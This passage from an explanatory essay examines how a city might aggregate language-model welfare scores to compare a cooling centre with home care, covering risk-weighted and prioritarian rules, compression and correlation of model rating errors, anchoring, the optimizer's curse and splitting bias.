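With r(p) = p², Plan A is worth 0.81 × 20,000 = 16,200 and Plan B is worth 0.64 × 45,000 = 28,800, so home care still ranks first. But if the chance of recruiting carers were only 0.5, the rules would rank the plans differently. Plan B would have a higher expected total than Plan A (22,500 against 18,000) but a lower risk-weighted value (11,250 against 16,200).

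The rule does not value a benefit in proportion to its probability. With r(p) = p², for example, halving the chance of a benefit cuts its value to a quarter. The rule also gives up separability across outcomes, because an outcome's weight depends partly on the probability of getting something better, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. The code therefore has to sort all the outcomes before it can value any of them.

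A city that makes many decisions also faces a practical difficulty, because the total depends on whether it values them separately or together. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 100 points is worth 25, so two such chances valued separately are worth 50. If they are independent and the city values them together, they are worth 62.5, because it is unlikely that both will fail. Someone also has to choose r for the city. A person deciding about a job can use their own attitude to risk, but a city's residents may have very different attitudes.

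In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak applies the same idea to people. The code would sort them from worst off to best off and give more weight to those at the bottom. If Ann is at 4 and Bob at 10, the average is 7, but with r(p) = p² the weighted value is 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5, so it would be better for both to be at 6, despite the lower average. Ann's weight depends on Bob being better off, so this view gives up separability across people, which ordinary prioritarianism keeps. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that Buchak's extension of the view to uncertain prospects can conflict with every rational individual's preferences and can favor options certain to lead to worse distributions.

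### Writing another rule into the code

A city that wants to give priority to people whose lives have gone badly can change a few lines of the program. Let L be a person's lifetime welfare under the baseline, in the same points as the scores and counted from the neutral point. The code adds up the person's gains over all periods first, and then applies a concave function f, one that rises more and more slowly:

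```
for each outcome o, person i:
    gain = sum over t of d[t] * w[i,t,o]
    V[a] = V[a] + p[o] * (f(L[i] + gain) - f(L[i]))
```

The square root is a simple choice for f as long as no lifetime total is negative. A visitor to the cooling centre gains 10 points in total and a home care client gains 900. The results depend on how well their lives have gone:

| Rule | Visitor's L | Client's L | Plan A | Plan B |
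|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Not needed | Not needed | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Square root | 90,000 | 40,000 | 30.0 | 89.5 |
| Square root | 40,000 | 250,000 | 45.0 | 36.0 |

If the clients have had worse lives than the visitors, Plan B's lead grows from double to about triple. If they have had long and very happy lives, and the visitors have not, Plan A comes first, even though the clients are the ones who are frail now. Someone who thinks this is wrong may want to give priority to people who are badly off now, which would mean applying f to each period instead of the whole life.

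The new rule keeps several properties of the sum. A higher score never lowers the total, twice as many people with the same lives and gains count twice as much, and half the probability counts half as much. Duration sensitivity holds only approximately. Doubling a client's gain from 900 to 1,800 points almost doubles its contribution, because both gains are small next to a lifetime total of 40,000. The approximation is much worse for larger gains. If a visit saves a young person with 10,000 points so far, 30,000 further points add √40,000 − √10,000 = 100, but 60,000 add only about 165.

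The rule loses separability across time, since the value of a day of care now depends on the rest of the person's life. It also conflicts with Harsanyi's third premise. Suppose a resident can have a lifetime total of 63,000 for certain, or an even chance of 40,000 or 90,000. The gamble has the higher average, 65,000, so under premise 3 it is the better choice if nobody else is affected and her good is measured by expected welfare. But under the square root the gamble scores (200 + 300) / 2 = 250 and the certain option scores 251, so the code would choose the certain option for her.

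A concave function also turns random errors into a bias. In a plain sum, overestimates and underestimates of equal size and likelihood cancel out on average. Suppose the model estimates the young person's 30,000 points as either 12,500 or 47,500, with equal chances. The average estimate is correct, but the transformed gains are 50 and about 140, which average 95 instead of 100. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is never higher than the function's value at the average. Overestimates add less than underestimates take away, so noisy scores make a plan look worse than it is. The city can reduce the bias by averaging repeated scores before applying f, but averaging doesn't remove errors that all the scores share.

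Errors in the lifetime totals have the opposite effect. If the model estimates a client's L as either 22,500 or 57,500 when it is really 40,000, her 900 points get about 8% too much weight on average. These totals are also much harder to estimate than a day's gain, and the plain sum does not need them.

### What people choose

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to make choices of this type. Participants rated imaginary lives for satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then chose between keeping a life for certain and taking a medical gamble that could make it better or worse. In another set of questions, they took the role of a policymaker and chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that would benefit some people and harm others. They were told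 that the policy would affect them too, but not whether it would benefit or harm them.

Some questions compared a life typically rated 6 with a gamble between an 8 and a 4. Someone who averaged the ratings would accept any risk of the worse life below 1 in 2. The median response for a personal choice fell between the two highest risks on offer, 1 in 2 and 1 in 5. For the policy, it fell between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10, which means the drop from 6 to 4 counted about six times as much as the rise from 6 to 8. Across the questions that did not involve death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality. Neither attitude was related to their politics.

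Cooper and colleagues then calculated what level of satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution in the UK, where the mean is 7.45. The answer was between 5.69 and 6.99, or 0.46 to 1.76 points below the mean, depending on which choices they used and how they combined them. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and the survey offered risks as low as one in a million. A typical correction for this reduced the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74 points.

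These choices are evidence against adding up satisfaction ratings, but not necessarily against adding up welfare. Perhaps going from 4 to 6 improves a life more than going from 6 to 8, in which case the city should convert the ratings to welfare before adding them. Or participants may have wanted to give priority to the worse off. Sen and Harsanyi's dispute was about the same ambiguity. However, 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, although not knowing one's place in society should make the two equivalent. This suggests a concern beyond each person's own welfare, but Cooper and colleagues mention other explanations, such as caution when one does not know what other people would prefer.

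If the city adopted the factor of six from the policy questions, its decision would depend on which group was worse off. If the clients were at about 4 and the visitors at about 6, home care's lead would grow. If the levels were reversed, the cooling centre (Plan A) would count for roughly 108,000 against 36,000 for home care (Plan B), and the city would open the centre.

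## What happens to errors in the scores when they are multiplied and added?

If the head counts, durations and probabilities are right, each total depends on a single score. Plan A's total is 18,000 times the score for a day at the cooling centre, and Plan B's is 12,000 times the score for a day of home care. Home care ranks first if a day of it does more than 1.5 times as much good as a day at the centre. The scores are +3 for home care and +1 for the centre, a ratio of 3. If both scores are 40% too high, the totals are wrong but the ranking is the same, because the ratio hasn't changed. The ranking reverses if errors in the scores hide a true ratio below 1.5.

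### Compressed differences

Marks and Vollberg found compression in isolated ratings of money, which would shrink this ratio. They tested nine chat models and one base model, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. In the main task, the model had a 50% chance of a stated gain or loss and otherwise got nothing. Each chat model rated the outcomes as 30 simulated participants.

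A lower exponent means that a model compresses more. The exponents for isolated ratings were at most 0.37. The standard estimate for people is 0.88, although it comes from choices rather than ratings. Only GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated all the amounts in one request, which brought their exponents close to 1. In a second experiment, about gains and losses on shares, exponents were similarly 0.26 to 0.43 for isolated ratings and 0.98 to 0.99 for ratings made together.

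The table extends the earlier calculation for an exponent of 0.2 to other exponents from the main task. It assumes the true ratio is 3 and the centre still scores +1.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Home care score | Plan B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Kimi K2.5, gains in isolation | 1.25 | 14,950 |
| 0.37 | Highest in isolation | 1.50 | 18,000 |
| 0.56 | Highest with earlier ratings in view | 1.85 | 22,200 |
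| 0.98 | Highest with all amounts together | 2.94 | 35,200 |

Plan A's total is 18,000, so the order reverses when the exponent falls below about 0.37. The cooling centre would therefore rank first under almost every isolated curve in the main task.

It is an assumption that this result for money also applies to welfare. A description of a day with home care gives the model much more information than a request about £5, which contains little besides the number. The models also rated how they themselves would feel, not how a frail resident would.

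Scoring each effect in isolation hides the head counts from the model, but it may shrink the difference between the scores for a slight benefit and a large one. The city can avoid this trade-off with the joint request suggested earlier, if it describes one visitor and one client and leaves out how many there are of each.

It is less certain that comparison alone makes the ratings more proportional. Rating everything together also produces a list, and that format might lead a model to spread its numbers out. But exponents rose even when the models rated one amount at a time with their earlier ratings in view, so comparison probably matters. Those runs varied a lot, with some almost proportional and others close to a single step.

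In the isolated ratings, eight of the nine chat models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the very top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway down. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally, and when making choices they typically give losses about twice as much weight as gains. The base model also favoured gains, which suggests that the asymmetry comes at least partly from training text, where positive words are more common than negative ones. This evidence is preliminary because the base model answered an older version of the questions. When the models rated all the amounts together, the asymmetry disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly in Kimi K2.5.

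This would matter for any plan that harms some people. Suppose noise from the cooling centre's generators lowers the welfare of 1,000 neighbours by a point a day. Their loss is 1,000 × 10 × 1 × 0.9 = 9,000 points, which halves Plan A's total to 9,000. If the model's scores capture only half of this loss, the total is 13,500 instead.

The same models were much better at choosing between a gamble and a sure amount. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Others were less consistent, and GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles with the lower expected value. The preference for gains mostly disappeared. A model's ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than the amounts of money did.

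So a model that gives £1 and £10 nearly the same rating may still treat them very differently in a decision. This is a reason to ask the model directly how many days at the centre would do as much good as one day of home care, since that ratio decides the city's case. But the result for money may not carry over to home care, because a model can choose between gambles by doing arithmetic on the amounts, and a description of home care contains no amounts.

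### How errors add up

Compression affects every score in a similar way. Other errors are closer to random and partly cancel in a sum. How much they cancel depends on how independent they are.

Suppose the program adds n scores, each with a typical error of σ (its standard deviation), and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, which gives

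```
variance of the sum      = n × σ² + n × (n − 1) × r × σ²
typical error of the sum = σ × √( n × (1 + (n − 1) × r) )
```

When n terms are added, each with a typical error of σ, the error of the sum depends on r, the correlation between any two of their errors. The sum's typical error is σ√n if the errors are independent (r = 0) and σn if they are fully shared (r = 1). The sum also grows with n, so as n increases, independent errors shrink relative to the total but shared errors do not.

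Suppose the model scores each of the 50 home care clients separately, with a typical error of 1 point a day that lasts for the whole 300 days. Multiplying by 300 days and the probability of 0.8 gives these errors in Plan B's total:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in Plan B's total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 4,100 |
| 0.5 | 8,600 |
| 1 | 12,000 |

If all 50 clients get the same score, the last row applies, because the code adds the same error 50 times. Separate scores would reduce the error to 1,700 only if the model's errors for different clients were independent. Even a small correlation between errors can greatly increase the total error in a large group. For the 2,000 visitors to the cooling centre, a correlation of 0.1 makes the typical error 14 times as large as it would be with independent errors.

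When the code multiplies factors with small independent errors, the squares of the percentage errors add up. If the head count and the probability each have an error of 10% and the score has an error of 30%, the product has an error of about √(10² + 10² + 30²) = 33%. A perfect head count would reduce this only to 32%, so the city should spend its effort on the score.

### When does splitting an estimate help?

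An estimate made in parts has an error in each part, whereas a direct estimate has a single error. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived a formula for the random error of a probability calculated from parts and compared it with the error of a direct judgement.

Suppose the chance that carers visit every day depends on whether a staffing agency signs a contract. Let q be the chance that it signs, a the chance of daily visits if it does, and b the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is

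```
p = q × a + (1 − q) × b
```

If the three estimates have small independent errors with the same standard deviation σ, the variance of p is approximately

```
σ² × [ (a − b)² + q² + (1 − q)² ]
```

Splitting reduces the error if the term in square brackets is less than 1. With q = 0.5, a = 0.95 and b = 0.65, the overall chance is 0.8 and the term is 0.59. If each estimate is typically off by 0.1, the combined estimate is typically off by 0.077. But if b were 0.05, the term would be 1.31 and the typical error 0.114, slightly more than the 0.1 of an equally good direct estimate. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on the contract, so nearly all of any error in q would carry over into the result.

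Splitting also helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions either directly or through a related event. According to *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, the answers assembled from parts were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

None of this helps against a shared bias. If the model overestimates a and b by 0.1 each, p is also too high by 0.1.

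### Why more opinions add little

Averaging a hundred home care scores from the model instead of five would give a more stable result but, as with the repeated essay marks, not necessarily a more accurate one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates four sources of unreliability in model judges: random variation between runs, systematic bias, sensitivity to wording and settings, and disagreement between models. Repeating the same request reduces only the random variation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges with very consistent verdicts often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

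Agreement between repeats isn't a good measure of the model's uncertainty. In Sunkavalli's essay study, between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The city could make five scores agree by lowering the temperature.

A formula from survey statistics converts k correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

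```
effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured r for repeated verdicts from the same model. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, r was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. By the formula, five repeats are worth 1.0 to 1.4 independent verdicts. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five.

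Using different models helps more, but not by much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

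Probabilities have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Models also tend to share their high-confidence mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 252 language model verdicts on 84 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. Of those verdicts, 96% repeated the wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. On medical conversations the overlap was smaller, but still well above chance.

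These studies all used verdicts or forecasts, so the correlations for welfare scores may differ. But the city shouldn't treat agreement between three models as three independent pieces of evidence. A few ratings from people who have received home care would probably be more informative than a fourth model.

### Earlier scores as anchors

A program can also create correlated errors by showing the model its previous scores. For example, the city might revise its home care plan and ask for a new score with the old record still in the request.

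*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* measured this effect in 192,000 evaluations of 20 fixed texts by eight models. The random marks shown to the judges were always below the pass mark of 4 out of 5, and they lowered the average mark given by seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and almost nothing for two of the three Llama models. A drop proportional to GPT-4.1's would be 1.6 points on the city's 20-point scale. If it affected only home care, Plan B's total would fall to about 16,300, and the cooling centre would come first.

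Telling the model to ignore the earlier score did not help in the one numerical test. With GPT-4.1 and a single text, the drop was 0.43 points without a warning and 0.46 with one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. When the model instead sorted business messages into three categories, a warning did prevent the average loss of accuracy. Leaving out the earlier score is simpler and more dependable than adding a warning.

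In the experiments with money, seeing earlier ratings brought the scores closer to proportionality. Those ratings were for other amounts and gave the model something to compare with, whereas the harmful marks were presented as being about the same text the model was judging. The city can therefore show the model other days with agreed scores, but should not show it an earlier score for the same cell.

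### A misplaced zero

The same error in every score can reverse the ranking, as 4 extra points per cell did in the earlier example. It also distorts the ratio between the scores. An extra 3 points would turn +1 and +3 into 4 and 6, so a day of home care would seem 1.5 times as good as a day at the centre instead of 3 times.

Constant errors of this size are common in essay marking. On four sets of English essays, every model in Sunkavalli's panel gave lower marks than two trained human markers, by an average of 12% to 31% of the range of marks. The two humans differed by about 1%. A welfare scale may be easier to use correctly, because "no difference from the baseline" is a clearer reference point than an average essay. The city can check this by including in each request a day on which nothing changes and seeing whether the model gives it a 0.

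If something that should score 0 gets a 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from the other scores is a reasonable first correction, but it works fully only if the error is the same across the whole scale. In two of the four sets of essays, the models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and in the fourth the models were harsher on weak essays.

### How well do models predict reported wellbeing?

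Surveys offer a more direct test, because they record how satisfied people say they are. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction from their answers about matters such as income, health and work. The predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression fitted to other people in the same survey. Some of the difference may arise because the models answered on a scale from 0 to 10, while the survey's scale starts at 1.

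Errors were largest for the least satisfied people, who could well include many home care clients. The models also exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction, and underestimated the importance of feeling free. They missed most of the differences between countries. After adjusting for personal circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it in the survey, but the predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States.

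Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 people. Among people with similar incomes, the predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the real answers. This is not necessarily a fault, because the best guess for each person leaves out everything the profile does not mention, so good predictions should vary less than the truth. The predictions of ordinary regressions also varied less than the real answers.

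For the city, differences between groups matter more. In the survey, average satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each of ten income steps. The models' predictions rose slightly too much, by 0.24 to 0.28. They showed no sign of the severe compression seen in the ratings of money, even though each request described only one person. So an exponent of 0.2 is probably too pessimistic when the descriptions are detailed.

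However, a welfare score is a difference between two versions of the same person's life, and these studies mostly compare different people. People with higher incomes also differ in health, education and work. Powdthavee changed only the income in 2,000 profiles, and Claude Sonnet 5's predictions rose by 0.15 points per step. This increase can't be checked against the survey, because nobody took it twice with different incomes and everything else the same. The city's home care score has the same problem until someone compares clients with similar people who did not get visits.

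A model can also have high overall accuracy while often misclassifying people in a smaller class. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports that language models classified people as satisfied or not with about 93.5% accuracy, but the best score on a measure that counts both classes equally was 73%. A gap like this usually means that one class is much larger than the other. The dissatisfied minority may be exactly the people who stand to gain from a city's plans.

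### Why the highest total is probably too high

Even if every plan's total is right on average, the winner's total tends to be too high, because an upward error helps a plan win. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

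When the options are equally good, the winner's total is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, and about 2.5 with 100. The city has only two plans, but it could ask a language model to draft 100 variants of the home care plan and let the code choose the one with the highest total. If the variants were equally good and each total had an independent error with a standard deviation of 5,000 points, the winner's total would be about 12,500 points too high on average.

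The effect is weaker when one option really is much better than the rest. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but the corrections did not change this conclusion. Errors that all the options share don't cause the effect, because they don't change which option scores highest.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. In the simplest version, the adjusted total is

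```
m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)
```

Here m is the average value of similar plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the typical error of the estimate. The larger σ is, the closer the result is to m.

Suppose similar plans have been worth 15,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000. The city knows a lot about cooling centres, so Plan A's total has a typical error of 6,000, compared with 20,000 for Plan B's. The adjustment then moves Plan A from 18,000 to 17,200 and Plan B from 36,000 to 19,200. Plan B still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 18,000 to 2,000. If both totals had the same error, the adjustment would shrink the lead but could not change the order.

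### Reducing the errors

The easiest precaution is to include the same calibration set in every request. This set would extend the written anchors to perhaps ten scored days, ranging from one on which nothing changes to one free of severe pain. People should score these days, because the model will follow the scores even if they are wrong. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge's scores shift with the score attached to a reference answer, the order of the criteria and the labels of the score levels. The city should therefore keep the labels fixed and check whether the results change when it shuffles the days.

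Recalibrating the scores against human ratings also helps somewhat. In the essay study, the models' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Subtracting each model's average error reduced this to 167 when the average was measured on ten human-marked essays, and to 160 when it was measured on 100. Fitting a straight line between the model's marks and the human ones reduced it to 154. A more flexible curve did worse, at 178, because it fitted noise in the sample. Most of the error remained in every case because recalibration can't correct a model's misjudgments of particular essays.

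Severe compression is also hard to undo with a formula. If the exponent is 0.2, raising the scores to the power of 5 turns 1.25 back into 3, but it also magnifies every other error. A score that is 10% too high becomes 61% too high, because 1.1⁵ = 1.61. It is better to get less compressed scores from the start.

Another option is to include survey findings in the request to the model. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. This made its predictions for four African countries more accurate, though still too high. It also changed the predictions for countries not mentioned in the added sentence. A city that adds a fact about frail residents should therefore check the scores of its other groups.

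Finally, the city can use ranges in place of single numbers. It can base the width of each range on how far the model's scores have been from human ratings in the past. This is better than asking the model for several estimates and how likely each is, which can make the answers worse. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking for five estimates with weights gave an average error on probability problems 2.75 percentage points higher than asking for the five estimates alone. The five estimates also come from one answer, so they aren't independent.

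Code can then carry the ranges through to the result by drawing random errors thousands of times and counting how often each plan wins. It should draw an error shared by several cells once per run. If it draws that error separately for each cell, the errors will cancel in the simulation when they would not in reality. Suppose the typical error is 1 point for home care and 0.3 for the cooling centre, and both errors are normally distributed. Home care wins in about 91% of runs if the errors are independent and in about 96% if their correlation is 0.5, because a model that scores one plan too high then usually scores the other too high as well.

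Both percentages assume that the scores of +3 and +1 are right on average. The simulation can't detect compression, which would shift the middle of the range, not just widen it. So the city should publish the break-even ratio of 1.5 next to the percentages, and ask people who have used both services whether a day of home care is worth more to them than a day and a half at the centre.

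## How much does the total depend on how people, periods and effects are divided?

The cooling centre's +1 covers everything a visitor gains in a day. For more detail, the model might score better sleep, more comfort and fewer falls separately. If +1 is the smallest gain the model ever gives, each effect gets +1 and the day gets +3. Plan A's total then triples from 18,000 to 54,000, which puts it ahead of home care's 36,000, although the centre has not changed.

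*Refinement invariance* means that the total stays the same when someone splits a cell into smaller cells that describe the same facts. The aggregation rule has this property for people. If a group of n people consists of smaller groups with head counts n_i and scores w_i, then

```
Σ_i ( p × n_i × d × w_i ) = p × n × d × w     where w = Σ_i ( n_i × w_i ) / n
```

so the total changes only if the average score changes. Suppose the 2,000 visitors are 300 children, 700 adults under 65, 600 people aged 65 to 79, and 400 aged 80 or over. If every group scores +1, the contributions are 2,700, 6,300, 5,400 and 3,600, which again add up to 18,000. The same reasoning applies to dividing the ten days into shorter periods.

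Unlike people and periods, effects have no head count or length to divide. Sleep, comfort and fewer falls could be worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 1, but the model has to scale each score down to match its share of the day. The code adds the scores whether or not the model has done this.

The total can change after a split even when the finer scores are right. If the model gives the oldest visitors +3 and everyone else +1, the average is 1.4 and the total is 25,200. That may be a correction, because the original description, "visitors", didn't specify that a fifth of them are 80 or over. When a split adds no information, the two totals should match.

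### Compressed scores favour long lists

The example with three scores of +1 is an extreme case of compression. Suppose that the score for a gain of size x is c × x^k, like the curves fitted to models' ratings of money, where k is the exponent. If someone splits the gain into m equal parts, the scores add up to

```
m × c × (x/m)^k = m^(1−k) × c × x^k
```

The sum is therefore m^(1−k) times the score for the whole. With three parts and a score of +1 for the whole day, Plan A's total depends on the exponent like this:

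| Exponent k | Factor | Plan A's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 1.00 | 18,000 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 18,400 |
| 0.56 | 1.62 | 29,200 |
| 0.37 | 2.00 | 36,000 |
| 0.20 | 2.41 | 43,300 |
| 0 (every gain gets the same score) | 3.00 | 54,000 |

If the city also splits home care into three equal effects, both totals grow by the same factor and the ranking does not change. The ranking can change when one plan is described in more detail than the other, for instance when the centre's brochure lists three benefits and the home care contract mentions only daily visits.

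### The splitting effect in people

Decision analysts have known about a similar problem since the 1980s. In their method, a person weights each objective of a decision, such as low cost or clean water, by importance, and the weights sum to 1. Dividing an objective into more detailed attributes should not change its total weight.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives, keeping the objectives the same but varying the number of attributes describing them from three to six. The parts described in more detail got significantly more weight. This happened with several weighting techniques, but somewhat less with those that derived the weights from holistic judgements.

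An example in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives an idea of how much the division matters. One objective had two attributes and the other had four. When people weighted the two objectives directly, each got about half the weight on average. When they weighted the six attributes instead, the second objective's four attributes got 0.64 in total. These averages are close to the 0.50 and 0.67 that the second objective would get if people gave every item the same weight.

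Averages over large groups can mislead here, though, because they tend towards equal weights even if individuals' weights don't (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998, *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*). One participant in Pöyhönen's example was almost perfectly consistent, giving the whole objective a weight of 0.77 and its parts a total of 0.79. The full experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it.

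There are several explanations for the effect, and they may all be partly right:

- Weber and colleagues think that attributes come to mind more easily when someone spells them out.
- *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start from equal weights and then adjust them too little.
- Pöyhönen argues that people's numbers mostly express a rank order, so the numbers hardly shrink when an attribute covers less.
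- Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust a weight too little when the difference between an attribute's best and worst level changes. Half an attribute has less at stake than the whole, so the same mistake would make its weight too high.

A warning is not enough to prevent the effect. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested instruction and training with residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. The effect appeared even when participants were told to avoid it, according to the review *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018).

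The same review examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions and found something like the opposite effect. In most of them, people first divided the weight among the main objectives and then divided each share among its parts. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, the parts of the smallest objective got more weight each than the parts of the largest one. Some of those parts may have been more important, but in about a third of the sets, the two objectives had roughly equal totals no matter how many parts each had, which suggests that people did not give enough weight to an objective that covered more.

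Because the weights in these studies sum to 1, a detailed objective can gain only as much weight as the others lose. A plain sum of welfare scores has no such limit, so a language model that makes the same mistake could distort the total more.

### How long are the lists that models write?

The best evidence on models comes from SafetyAnalyst, whose developers had five large models list the possible harms and benefits of complying with a request. For harmful requests, the average number of stakeholders ranged from 10.7 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 22.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The number of actions per stakeholder and of effects per action also varied. Multiplying the averages reported by Li and colleagues gives a rough number of effects per request:

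| Model | Stakeholders | Harmful effects | Beneficial effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.7 | 130 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 13.6 | 410 | 330 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.0 | 720 | 610 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.7 | 240 | 290 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 | 490 | 870 |

If every harm counted −1 and every benefit +1, a typical harmful request would total about −110 with the larger Llama model's list and +380 with Claude's. Even the sign of the plain sum would therefore depend on which model wrote the list. Each model received a different sample of requests, which could explain part of the difference. But each sample contained at least 458 harmful requests from the same collection, so sampling probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

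A longer list of stakeholders may be better because it includes people whom a shorter one leaves out, or it may only divide the same people more finely or contain overlapping entries. We can't tell which from the number of stakeholders alone. If the formula included head counts, dividing people more finely would be harmless, because 22 groups of residents still add up to the same number of residents. SafetyAnalyst's formula has no head counts, so each additional stakeholder adds a full set of effects.

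The fitted weights can offset some of this. Li and colleagues fitted separate weights to the lists from each of three large models and tested them on 300 other requests. The F1 scores were 87.7 for Gemini, 88.1 for the smaller Llama model and 91.8 for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had listed about three times as many harmful effects as Gemini. The weights can compensate because the verdict depends only on whether the sum is above zero. If a model usually lists twice as many benefits as harms, halving the weight of benefits corrects for this. The comparison leaves out Claude and the larger Llama model, which wrote the longest lists.

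Fitting the weights corrects a model's consistent biases, but not chance variation in the length of its lists from one request to the next. It also requires plans with known welfare totals, and the city has none. Even if it had some, the city would have to refit the weights whenever it changed the model that writes the lists.

### Days, years or whole lives

The choice of period can change the total even if the code multiplies every score by the right number of days. A single score for a long period should be the average over that period, but a model may instead score the part that stands out. Suppose a client gains 6 points a day during the ten hot days, when a visit can prevent heatstroke, and 2 points a day for the 290 days afterwards. Her gain over the 300 days is 10 × 6 + 290 × 2 = 640 points, or about 2.1 a day, and Plan B's total is 25,600. If the model scores the whole period at +3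 because the heatwave dominates the description, the total is 36,000.

Rounding becomes a serious problem when each period is a whole life. A visitor gains 10 points from the centre, and a life of 80 years has about 29,200 days, so the average gain is 0.0003 points a day. A model that answers in whole numbers must return either 0, which removes Plan A's benefit, or +1, which makes its total about 53 million. Home care has the same problem, because 900 points over a lifetime come to 0.03 a day.

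Very short periods need more requests and can hide gradual changes. A client may get stronger over several months of regular meals, but the difference between one day and the next is too small to score. It is therefore sensible to keep the day as the unit and start a new period only when circumstances change, such as at the end of the heatwave.

### Unlike people in one group

A single group score can miss people who differ from the typical member, like the five clients who cannot get out of bed unaided. It can also hide harm. Suppose 1,600 of the visitors gain 1.5 points a day, but the other 400 lose a point because the walk to the centre exhausts them. The true average is still +1, but a model that scores only the typical visitor would return +1.5, and Plan A's total would be 27,000. The city would also miss an easy way to improve the plan by offering those 400 people transport.

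If the city gives priority to people whose lives have gone badly, grouping people can change the result even when every average is correct. Suppose two clients each gain 900 points, one with a lifetime total of 10,000 and the other with 90,000. Under the square-root rule, their gains count for 4.4 and 1.5, or 5.9 together. If the program treats them as two people with the average total of 50,000, their gains count for only 4.0 together. A city that uses this rule should group people by how well their lives have gone as well as by how much they gain.

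### When does more detail help?

The total can depend on how it is divided, but that is not a reason to ask the model for it directly. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some estimated the quantity directly, and others estimated several parts, which were then multiplied. The table shows typical errors as ratios, so 2 means an estimate was twice or half the true value.

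| Quantity | Direct estimate | Product of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
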